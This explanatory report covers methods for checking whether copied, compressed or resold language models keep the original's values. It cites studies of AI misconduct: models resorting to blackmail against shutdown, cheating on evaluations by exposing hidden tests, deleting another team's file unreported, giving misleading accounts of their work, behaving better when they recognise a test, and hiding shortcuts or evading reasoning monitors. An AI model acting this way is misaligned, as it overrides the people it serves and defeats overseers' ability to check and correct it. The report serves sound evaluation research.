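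Like any ordinary significance test, this one can't show that the two models are the same. It can also miss changes in values, because its kernel compares replies one position at a time. Suppose a prompt asks for an example of a secret and whether to tell it. Half of the original's replies are "Affair: tell" and half are "Debt: keep", while the copy's are split evenly between "Affair: keep" and "Debt: tell". Each word is as common at each position in the copy's replies as in the original's, so the MMD is 0 even though the copy has reversed its advice. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel can't distinguish every pair of distributions. Other kernels can, but they may need far more replies.

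### What an audit of unofficial services found

Shadow APIs are unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of them in use across 187 research papers and audited three, testing eight models on each. They first used a fingerprinting tool, which sends a fixed set of questions and identifies the known model whose answers are closest. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. They then applied Model Equality Testing to answers on up to four sets of questions and found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons.

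They warn against treating a pass as proof that a service is faithfully serving the model, because the test covers only the replies it examined. For example, the fingerprint for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the advertised model on all three services, and its answers to competition mathematics problems passed the equality test. But its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, against 83.82% through Google's official service, and the audit could not establish why. On one type of disguised harmful request, the official model's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the shadow services' answers about 0.67, so a researcher using a shadow service would have thought the model safer than it was.

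Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also set up services whose true models they knew. Model Equality Testing accepted 18.67% of the substitutes and wrongly flagged 4.67% of the genuine services. The fingerprinting tool accepted 5% of the substitutes.

A provider can make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask each service for random numbers and strings, then use the replies to identify the model behind it and estimate the fraction of requests that are substituted. Honest providers also make detection harder when they change sampling settings or add system prompts without saying so. Such changes tend to shift all the replies together, while occasional substitution adds individual replies that look out of place, so *API-TAIL* (2026) corrects for the general shift and counts the odd replies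 that remain.

The biggest worry for a test of values is that the provider will recognize it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions "fairwashing", in which a provider gives ordinary users a biased model but switches to an unbiased one during an audit. Well-known moral dilemmas would be easy to recognize, so the tester should also write new ones and mix them all with ordinary requests.

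### A sharper check with a shared random seed

Above temperature zero, the original could have given many different replies, and a test of distributions has to accept all of them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this variation. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to every token's score and picking the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. If the provider and the tester agree on a seed, the tester can work out which token the original would have chosen.

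Suppose the original gives "keep" a score of 2.0 and "tell" 1.9, and the noise adds 0.1 and 0.8. The totals are 2.1 and 2.7, so the model should write "tell". If the service returned "keep", the gap between the two totals is 0.6, far more than a rounding error of a hundredth could explain. The tester runs the service's whole reply through a trusted copy of the original in one pass, which is faster than generating it, and averages these gaps over many tokens. The tester sets the acceptable average by measuring honest runs, ideally on several kinds of hardware.

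Honest runs agreed on over 98% of tokens. The method distinguished a 4-bit copy almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). Smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect. For one of the three models, normal variation between chip types could hide a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. A second version of the method compares compressed activations and reached the same AUC for 4-bit copies with only 2 tokens. However, this version requires the provider to record and send the activations, and it doesn't check whether the provider sampled the reply honestly.

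This method checks the calculation, so a pass is evidence even about prompts that nobody tested, provided the service can't predict which replies the tester will check. That is an advantage over comparing answers to dilemmas. But the tester needs the original's weights, which rules out most outside users of closed models. Cryptographic proofs could in principle spare users from running the model, but Anchuri and colleagues put the time for a full proof at about 15 minutes for a model with up to 13 billion weights. Their own method spot-checks a few activations and takes milliseconds, but its main guarantee covers only substitutes that behave very differently from the original, which might not include a copy with one altered priority.

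### Whether two sets of weights share an origin

If the weights are available but don't match, one model may still descend from the other. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) tests whether two models started training from separate random weights. The units within a layer have no natural order, so the fifth unit of one model should resemble the fifth unit of an unrelated model no more than it resembles any other unit in that layer. In a fine-tuned copy, each unit usually still resembles the unit in the same position in the original. The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and measures how well the pairs preserve the original order. It then combines the results from all layers into one *p*-value.

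Among 21 models with the same design, the test identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train its parent. Someone could defeat this test by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues also built a version that works despite shuffling and across different designs. This version identified which layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model had gone into a smaller one.

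Testing whether a copy shares an origin with the original can expose a supplier who claims to offer a version of the original but has trained an unrelated model. A shared origin also suggests that the two models' internal parts still correspond closely enough to compare. Models with a shared origin tend to behave alike, too. When Gao and colleagues compared the output of 13 models, those from the same family were generally more similar than those of the same size.

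Models with shared ancestry don't always behave alike. *Independence Tests for Language Models* reports that CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 trained further on programming code, differed more from Llama 2 in its next-token distributions than two independently trained models did. Further training can also change a model's priorities, for example by putting loyalty above honesty, and the paper's test would very likely still trace the model to the original. However, the test counts a student model distilled from the original's answers as independent, however closely it imitates its teacher.

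## Choosing tests that reveal values

Unless the copy is exact, the tester has to compare what the original and the copy do in situations where values affect the choice. The situations chosen limit which differences the comparison can find. For example, if none of them requires giving something up to stay loyal, a copy that has lost its loyalty will pass.

Most items should make two values conflict, because almost any model will favour both loyalty and safety when it can have both. The wording should be simple enough for a copy that has lost some skill to follow. A battery needs some items on which the original is nearly undecided, where a small change in the copy or mere noise can flip the answer, and some on which it is firm, where flips are rarer and more serious. A pilot run on the original shows which items belong to each group.

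### One conflict, six instruments

Suppose a school bus driver has started having blackouts. He has told one friend and made her promise to keep it secret. A tester can turn this conflict between loyalty and preventing harm into at least six kinds of test:

| Instrument | Example item | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | "How important is it to you to keep a confidence, from 1 to 6?" | The model can rate every value highly |
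| Forced choice | "Which matters more here, keeping the promise or protecting the children?" | It rules out compromises |
| Dilemma | The friend explains the situation and asks what to do | It tests advice, not action |
| Task with tools | The model is drawing up the drivers' rota and finds the confession in a mailbox | It is expensive, and skill affects the result |
| Long conversation | The driver confides in the model and presses it for 30 messages to help him hide the blackouts | Two models' conversations soon diverge |
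| Open-ended audit | Another model looks for situations in which the model handles a secret badly | The auditor may look in different places each time |

Questionnaires are easy to run, and many allow comparison with surveys of people. But a model may have learned to describe itself in ways that don't match how it acts, and its description can depend on how the question refers to it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained experimental versions of Anthropic's Claude on documents about its constitution. The models answered differently when asked "what do you think" and "what does Claude think", and the gap persisted in a finished product, Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who asks the original one question and the copy the other could mistake this gap for a change in values.

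Forced choices show more directly how a model ranks its values, because it has to give something up. But they also exclude compromises that a sensible adviser would probably try first, such as persuading a driver to report himself. If the original looks for such compromises and the copy doesn't, a forced choice will miss the difference. A dilemma with a free answer can catch it, but then somebody has to sort the answers into categories. Famous dilemmas make poor tests, because a model has probably read many discussions of them and may just repeat one.

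Tasks with tools test what a model does when it can read files, run programs and send messages by itself. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an example from the safety firm Gray Swan. A model had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. OpenAI built a test to check whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the later GPT-6 Astra never did.

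The results of such tests depend on what the graders notice. When the evaluation group METR (2026) tried to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol could complete software tasks, the model often cheated. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a secret set of tests. METR concluded that the final score depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating, and that the instructions in the surrounding software could also affect how often a model cheats. The original and the copy therefore need the same instructions, tools and grading. A weaker copy may cheat less only because it can't find a way to, so the tester should check that it can cheat when told to.

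Long conversations test whether a model keeps a priority when the user flatters it, gets angry or persists. If the tester scripts the user's messages in advance, an unexpected answer from the model may make later messages nonsensical. If another model plays the user, the conversations with the original and the copy soon diverge. A compromise is to record a conversation with the original, cut it off just before a critical message, and give both models the same history. This isolates the choice at that point, but it doesn't show whether the copy would have given way earlier. Full conversations can show this, though each counts as only one observation.

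In an open-ended audit, one model invents scenarios and plays the people and tools in them, and a judge (usually also a model) scores the transcripts. Audits can reveal conduct that no test writer thought of. For a fair comparison, the tester should replay every scenario found with either model on the other. Otherwise the copy may look worse only because the auditor happened to find more revealing scenarios for it. The judge can also have blind spots. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training examples with the model that Anthropic used at the time to score Claude's answers, and got worse results than with a simpler filter. They believe that this scoring model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognizing good conduct in the situations they were studying.

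### Stated values and acted-on values

The evidence is mixed on whether what a model says about its values predicts what it does. If it did, asking the model questions would be enough. Kutasov and colleagues used a test in which a model with access to company email learns that the man about to wipe it is having an affair, and could threaten to expose him. Among their experimental models, those that gave better answers to open-ended questions about their values also tended to do better on this blackmail test. However, these models differed mainly in how much training they had received on the same kinds of document, which could have improved both scores. A copy that someone has compressed, or trained on customer-service transcripts, might change in what it says but not in what it does, or the reverse.

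The Claude 4 models illustrate the risk of testing values through conversation alone. Nearly all of their training in good conduct consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this had been enough for models that people used mostly for chat, but it was not enough when a model could act on its own, and some of the models then chose blackmail. A set of chat dilemmas would probably not have revealed this.

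A model's account of its own actions can also be wrong. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) examined runs that an automatic grader had flagged Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating on. The model's explanations gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, which changed what the code appeared to do, but they were so convincing that the grader seemed to be at fault. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a similar problem from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for two new models. Both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Because two models can do the same things and describe them with different candour, graders should work from the files a model changed and the messages it sent. They can score its final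 report separately, as a test of honesty.

### Reliability

A reliable test gives nearly the same score when nothing relevant has changed. Rewording a question usually changes the score more than repeating it does, as *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* showed with forced-choice questions. One remedy is to write several versions of each item and give them all to both the original and the copy. Each model's score on a loyalty item is then the share of versions in which it chose loyalty.

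Details that seem irrelevant can greatly change a test's results. In a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4 would sabotage cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues found much more misconduct when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suspect the other names detached the model from the character its safety training had built. A company that plans to run its copy as "Max" should therefore test the copy under that name, and test the original under both "Max" and its own name.

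The order of the options can also distort a forced choice. Suppose a model with no preference between loyalty and preventing harm picks whichever option comes first 60% of the time. It will appear to favour loyalty if the loyal option always comes first. If compression raises that rate to 70%, the copy will appear 10 points more loyal than the original, though neither has a preference. When every item is shown in both orders, both models choose loyalty 50% of the time.

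Even a perfectly repeatable answer to one dilemma is weak evidence of a general priority, because the details of the case also influence it. The remedy is more items. If, across a group of models, the answers to any two loyalty items have an average correlation of *r*, then the reliability of a total over *k* items is

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfectly consistent measure. With *r* = 0.1, ten items give a reliability of only 0.53, and 60 items give 0.87.

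Low reliability also makes different tests seem to disagree. Random error limits the expected correlation between two tests to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a questionnaire and a set of tool tasks each have a reliability of 0.5, their scores will typically correlate at no more than 0.5, even if the values a model states exactly match those it acts on. Models often change their questionnaire answers when they retake the test, so a weak correlation between questionnaire answers and conduct may be partly due to random error.

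### Validity

A test can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing, such as a model's skill at spotting the answer the test's author would approve of. A valid test of loyalty, for example, predicts loyal choices in other settings. To check a test made of loyalty dilemmas, a tester can give it to a varied group of models and see whether their scores predict how loyally they act in tasks that use tools. If the scores don't predict this, a match on the dilemmas is no evidence that the copy will behave like the original in those tasks.

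The tester can also check the battery by planting a change: training one version of the original to rank preventing harm above loyalty, and another on something unrelated, such as recipes. The battery should flag the first version and pass the second. Recipe training might change values too, so if the battery flags the second version, the tester should investigate before blaming the battery. *Geometry of Values* showed that even small models can learn a chosen ranking with light fine-tuning, so training the first version need not take much compute. If the battery misses the planted change, it will probably miss unexpected ones too. The planted change should be subtle, because almost any battery would detect an extreme one, such as training the model to betray every secret.

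### Laying out the battery

Suppose the tester chooses 12 values, including loyalty, honesty and fairness, and five kinds of situation: advice to a user, requests that affect the model itself, tasks with tools, long conversations, and decisions on behalf of an organisation. With 60 items for each combination of value and situation, the battery has 12 × 5 × 60 = 3,600 items. Each value can conflict with 11 others, so 60 items allow five or six for each conflict. The tester files each item under only one of the two conflicting values so that it isn't counted twice.

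The 720 tasks with tools account for much of the expense. For comparison, Gray Swan's test of cheating has 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. A tester with a small budget should probably cut the number of values before cutting the kinds of situation, because the experience with Claude 4 suggests that a model's conduct in one kind of situation may not predict its conduct in another. The final claim should then cover only the values tested.

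The layout gives 60 comparisons between the original and the copy, one for each combination of value and situation. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about three will look significant even if nothing has changed, so three significant results are no evidence that the copy has drifted. If the comparisons are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, and a critic who searches the results will almost always find an apparent change.

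The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so a *p*-value has to be below 0.05/60 ≈ 0.00083. Holm's method is slightly more lenient and gives the same protection. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/60, the second with 0.05/59 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the *k*-th smallest with 0.05 × *k*/60, finds the largest *k* that succeeds, and flags every comparison up to that point. Suppose five *p*-values are below 0.05:

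| Rank | *p*-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00083 | 0.00083 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.00085 | 0.00167 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.00086 | 0.00250 |
| 4 | 0.0030 | 0.00088 | 0.00333 |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.00089 | 0.00417 |

Holm's method flags only the first comparison, and Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first four. Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results at or below 5%, provided that the comparisons are independent or related in certain ways. Benjamini–Hochberg seems better for a first look at a copy, because a missed change usually does more harm than a false alarm that someone later clears up.

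A tester who can write more items can instead treat every uncorrected p-value below 0.05 as a lead and retest those combinations with fresh items. An unchanged combination would fail both rounds only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), so 60 of them would produce 0.15 false alarms on average.

These corrections cannot show that the copy kept the original's values. They make differences harder to detect, so a developer could get a clean result by adding comparisons. With 60 items in a combination and Bonferroni's threshold, an exact version of McNemar's test would flag nothing unless at least 12 items changed, even if all of them changed in the same direction. A claim of preservation needs an equivalence test, and 60 items are far too few for one with a narrow tolerance. The tester should run that test on larger groups, such as all 300 items for a value, and name those groups in advance.

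### Keeping the items out of training

If a developer trains the copy on the test battery, the copy can learn the answers without the priorities behind them. Training on similar items can have much the same effect. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of scenarios that resembled their tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well lowered its average rate of misconduct on the tests from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

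Training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much less common. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a finished model that Anthropic had trained on similar scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

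A different set of examples worked better, in which a user asked for advice about an ethical problem and the AI gave a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution. With only 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the original tests as it had with the largest set of imitation tests, which was about 85 million tokens, and it did better on a broader audit. So a model that scores well after training may have learned more than how to pass the test, but checking this requires a test that differs from the training.

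A tester should ask what kinds of scenario went into the copy's training and reserve at least one kind that the developer has never seen. If the developer has already trained the copy on blackmail stories, testing it with new blackmail stories is not enough. Writing the test items after training has ended also helps. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose initial training came before the publication of the blackmail scenario, so the models couldn't have read about it. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) a few days after publication to clarify which tests it had built after training.

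Contamination can also make a faithful copy look bad. If the original learned the answers to a published test, a student trained on the original's replies to very different prompts may score lower even where it shares the original's priorities. Private items avoid this too. But a provider may keep the prompts it receives, so an item is no longer reliably private once a tester has sent it to a hosted model.

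### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made remarks like the one in the title in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Newer models don't always say when they suspect a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored how much awareness of being tested affected its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that this awareness was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

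Test scores are most misleading for comparing two models when one recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose both models always behave well when they recognise a test. If the original mishandles secrets in 10% of real cases and recognises 20% of tests, it will fail 8% of the tests. A copy that mishandles secrets in 16% of real cases but recognises half of the tests will also fail 8%, so the scores will match even though the copy is worse in real use.

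Something like this may have happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened. The scores alone don't support that conclusion, since a model may notice a test and behave as it would have anyway. But the same problem had already come up with GPT-6 Astra. Transformer quotes the independent evaluator Apollo Research, which concluded that GPT-6 Astra's awareness of tests made its low rate of misbehaviour weak evidence for or against the model.

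A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and cheema criticises Anthropic for measuring mainly recognition. To measure the change in behaviour, peralice took a task that invited cheating and added one line to the prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The gap between the two versions therefore doubled, from 23 points to 46. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

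A tester can run part of the test battery on both the original and the copy, with and without a line about whether the model is being tested. If the line has a large effect on only one of them, their ordinary scores may not be comparable. The difference may also be a change in values, since under Claude's constitution the model should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the model may be indifferent to tests or may have recognised this one before it read the line.

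Realistic test items help more than warnings do. The tester can adapt real tasks and conversations, with the users' permission and without their names, and remove signs of an artificial set-up, such as a mailbox containing only the five messages relevant to the scenario. The tester can also compare how the models behave in real use after the switch, though by then a bad copy may already have done harm.

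### What written reasoning can add

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning may distinguish motives that lead to the same choice. In the blackmail test, models that made the threat often reasoned that they had to survive to fulfil their assigned goal. After training on the advice conversations, models were more likely to consider blackmail in their reasoning and reject it as a violation of privacy and a betrayal of ethical principles. A copy's reasoning might also show that it kept a secret only because it expected someone to check.

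A model's reasoning might also omit the shortcuts it takes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put pressure on the reasoning itself. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Shortcut-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the model to mention them less.

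These figures show how judging a copy by its reasoning alone could mislead. Suppose an original takes 1,000 shortcuts on a large battery of tests and mentions 888 of them. If a copy takes 26% more, or 1,260, and leaves 36.4% of those unmentioned, it mentions only about 801. Someone who looked only at the reasoning would report a 10% improvement, although the copy took more shortcuts and left about four times as many unmentioned.

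Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew it when the model came out because no test for it existed yet. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Finding no bad reasons in a copy's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it has none, particularly if its training rewarded or punished what it wrote.

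An openly bad reason deserves more attention, but it still needs checking. A tester can check any stated reason by changing the facts it depends on. If the copy writes that it will keep the bus driver's secret because he has already stopped driving, the tester can run the item again with the driver still at work. If the copy still keeps the secret, the reason it gave probably did not determine its choice.

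## Checking a compressed copy

A quantized copy has the same layers and vocabulary as its original, so a tester can compare their next-token distributions as well as their finished answers. Comparing the distributions can reveal shifts far too small to change a detectable number of answers to a set of dilemmas.

### What rounding does to the weights

Quantization software usually processes weights in small groups, often 64 at a time. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, give the basic rule for a weight *x*:

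rounded *x* = *s* × round((*x* − *z*)/*s*) + *z*

Here *z* is the starting point of the scale and *s* is the step between neighbouring levels. Four bits allow 16 levels. If the weights in a group run from −0.70 to 0.80, the levels are 0.1 apart, so weights of 0.34, −0.12 and 0.27 round to 0.3, −0.1 and 0.3. With inputs of 1, 2 and 1, the weighted sum changes from 0.37 to 0.40.

Eight bits give this group 256 levels about 0.006 apart, while three bits give it only 8, about 0.21 apart. One unusually large weight widens the gaps between levels for its whole group. If the largest weight were 6.8, the 4-bit levels would be 0.5 apart, and every weight between 0.05 and 0.55 would be rounded to 0.3. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ use sample texts to choose the rounded values, so two 4-bit copies of one model can have quite different errors. The measures below also work for pruned copies.

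### Three measures of change

Let *p*ₜ(*v*) be the probability that the original gives to token *v* at position *t* of a text, and *q*ₜ(*v*) the probability that the copy gives it. Over *T* positions,

KL divergence = (1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) ln[*p*ₜ(*v*)/*q*ₜ(*v*)]

total variation = (1/*T*) Σₜ ½ Σᵥ |*p*ₜ(*v*) − *q*ₜ(*v*)|

flip rate = (number of positions where the two models' most likely tokens differ)/*T*

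Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighted by the original's. Both are zero when the distributions are identical. The following two positions, each with only two possible tokens, show how the measures can disagree:

| Original | Copy | KL divergence | Total variation | Flip? |
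|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| keep 0.51, tell 0.49 | keep 0.49, tell 0.51 | 0.0008 | 0.02 | Yes |
| keep 0.90, tell 0.10 | keep 0.70, tell 0.30 | 0.116 | 0.20 | No |

The first copy now prefers the other advice, though it has hardly changed. The second still prefers the same advice but has changed much more, and at a temperature above zero it would advise telling three times as often as the original. A tester who counts only changes in the preferred advice would miss this larger change.

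### Why flips gather among near-ties

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted flips in compressed language models, meaning answers that changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmark tasks, accuracy usually stayed within 2 points of the original's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. They left out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the counts by 20% to 40% on multiple-choice tests. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so a tester should count every change.

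About as many answers improved as got worse, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the original's lead, the gap in probability between its first and second choices. The lead is usually smaller when the original is wrong, so its wrong answers change more easily. For example, a 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model changed 13.2% of the original's wrong answers on a broad exam but only 5.0% of its right ones.

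Shewale and colleagues, who compared quantized reward models with their originals, turn this into a formula. If the original prefers one answer by a margin *m*, and rounding adds random noise with standard deviation *σ* to that margin, then

probability of a flip = Φ(−|*m*|/*σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A preference as large as *σ* flips about 16% of the time, and one twice as large about 2%. In their smallest model 24.9% of decisions were within 2*σ* of a tie, against 7.0% in the largest. The formula somewhat overestimated flips in all 30 comparisons of ordinary reward models. It did badly with chat models used as judges, and for one of them it predicted 23.6% flips when 37.6% occurred. It can help a tester choose which dilemmas to repeat, but it can't replace running the copy.

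Flips that are balanced on ordinary questions can also become lopsided when the prompt argues for a wrong answer. When Shewale and colleagues added persuasive wrong answers to maths problems, one 4-bit method produced 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones. Another method, on a second family of models, shifted decisions in the opposite direction. A copy whose flips balance on ordinary dilemmas therefore also needs testing on dilemmas in which a user argues hard for the wrong side.

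### Converting a divergence into changed choices

Developers often publish a KL divergence for a compressed model without saying how many of the model's choices changed. Almeida Felicio's study of 802 altered copies of 19 models provides a conversion. Each copy and its original predicted every token of the same text, so both had the same preceding words. The flip rate divided by total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies.

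A total variation of 0.02 therefore means that the copy's top choice differs at about 2% of positions, or about six tokens in a 300-token answer. This estimate holds only while both models are given the same preceding text, but in use each continues from its own words. The ratio is also only an observed regularity, and it fell to 0.91 for one new model in a later test on computer code.

The number of flips grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.50 in the original. If the copy moves them to 0.51 and 0.49, total variation is 0.01 and KL divergence is about 0.0002. If it moves them to 0.52 and 0.48, total variation doubles to 0.02, but KL divergence quadruples to about 0.0008. This is because KL divergence is at its minimum when the two distributions match, and near a minimum a smooth curve rises with the square of the distance. The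 number of flips is roughly proportional to total variation. A flip happens when the shift exceeds the top token's lead in the original, and doubling all the shifts makes about twice as many near-ties close enough to flip.

An advertised improvement in KL divergence can therefore overstate how much better a copy is. Almeida Felicio examined models whose developer had trained them to withstand rounding. These models had 29% to 57% as much KL divergence as ordinary rounded copies, but 55% to 77% as many flips.

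The conversion from KL divergence also depends on the text. Two copies tested on 100 tokens could both average a KL divergence of 0.01, one with 0.01 at every token and the other with 1 at a single token and 0 elsewhere, but the second copy can have at most one flip. Solutions to maths problems resemble the second case, because most of their tokens are nearly certain. Across models and texts, the number of flips per unit of √KL varied about fourfold. When two copies came from different models and texts and their flip rates differed by at least 10%, KL divergence ranked them in the wrong order in 11% of cases, and total variation did so in 1%. For copies of the same model on the same text, KL divergence was wrong in only 0.2% of cases. Someone choosing between two published copies should therefore ask for total variation, and someone who can run both models can count flips.

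None of these numbers shows which changes matter morally. Six changed tokens might replace "however" with "but", or "keep his secret" with "tell the school". Copies with similar numbers can differ greatly even in ordinary skills. Almeida Felicio compared two pruned copies of one model that had the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate. One lost 33.3 points on maths problems and the other gained 4.8. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with 28 quantized versions of a Qwen model. KL divergence tracked benchmark scores across the whole set (rank correlation −0.72), but the correlation was zero among the versions closest to the original.

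A tester can measure values more directly by comparing the probabilities that the original and the compressed copy assign to the word that decides their advice. For a dilemma about a secret, the tester gives both models the same dilemma and the same opening of a reply, stopping just before the choice between "keep" and "tell". This works only if the advice depends on that word, so the tester should also have both models write some full replies.

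### Whether rounding brings back stereotypes

In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested whether three models became more socially biased when compressed. They used 12,148 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, all of which lack the information needed to answer them. For example, a question might mention a rich man and a poor man near a shop and ask which one stole something. The right answer is always that nobody can tell. They asked each model every question at five levels of precision, from 16 bits down to 3, with five random seeds and a temperature of 0.3, which produced 911,100 answers.

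For each model, they picked out the questions that had drawn no stereotyped answer from the original in any of the five runs. They then counted how many drew at least one from each copy:

| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Rise in perplexity, 4-bit | Rise in perplexity, 3-bit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
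| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

Rath and Maliakkal conclude that compression creates new biases that perplexity doesn't reveal. They write in the abstract that perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits for all three models, but their table shows a 10.5% rise for Phi. The conclusion fits Mistral best, because at 4 bits that model had the smallest rise in perplexity but the most questions with newly biased answers. At 3 bits, Phi's perplexity rose by 83%, which even a crude check would catch.

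The selection of questions is a bigger problem. The original may have given no stereotyped answers to a question in five runs just by chance. If it gives a stereotyped answer to some question 1% of the time, it has a 95% chance of giving none in five runs, and then a 4.9% chance of giving at least one in the next five. If every question were like this, an unchanged original would appear to develop new biases on 4.9% of them, which is within the range that the study found at 4 bits. The obvious control is to run the original again with new seeds, but Rath and Maliakkal report no such run.

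Luck probably played a smaller part than this. In their data, the original gave a stereotyped answer to nearly every question either in all five runs or in none, so few questions can have been borderline. The 8-bit copies changed on less than 1% of questions, but they used the same five seeds as the original. Two nearly identical models that draw the same random numbers will tend to give the same answers, so new seeds might produce more change. Luck can hardly explain the 17.7% or 21.1% at 3 bits, but it could explain a good part of the 2.2% at 4 bits.

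The averages over all 12,148 questions are better evidence because they involve no selection. Between 16 and 3 bits, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, and "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. These figures leave out answers that the software couldn't read, and the study doesn't report whether the 3-bit copies produced more of those. Part of the change may also come from a loss of skill. A model that could no longer follow the questions and guessed among the three options would give the stereotyped answer a third of the time. Mistral gave it more often than that at 3 bits, so guessing can't fully explain Mistral's result.

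Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found no general drift towards bias. They tested 50 quantized copies of ten models on 13 sets of questions. After correction for the number of tests, 11.4% of the overall bias scores had changed significantly, and scores were about as likely to fall as to rise. On BBQ the overall scores barely changed. These results may differ from Rath and Maliakkal's because Hua and colleagues selected each answer by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, and on BBQ their models gave "unknown" almost no probability. Rounding therefore could not make those models choose "unknown" much less often, whereas Rath and Maliakkal's original models chose it about three-quarters of the time.

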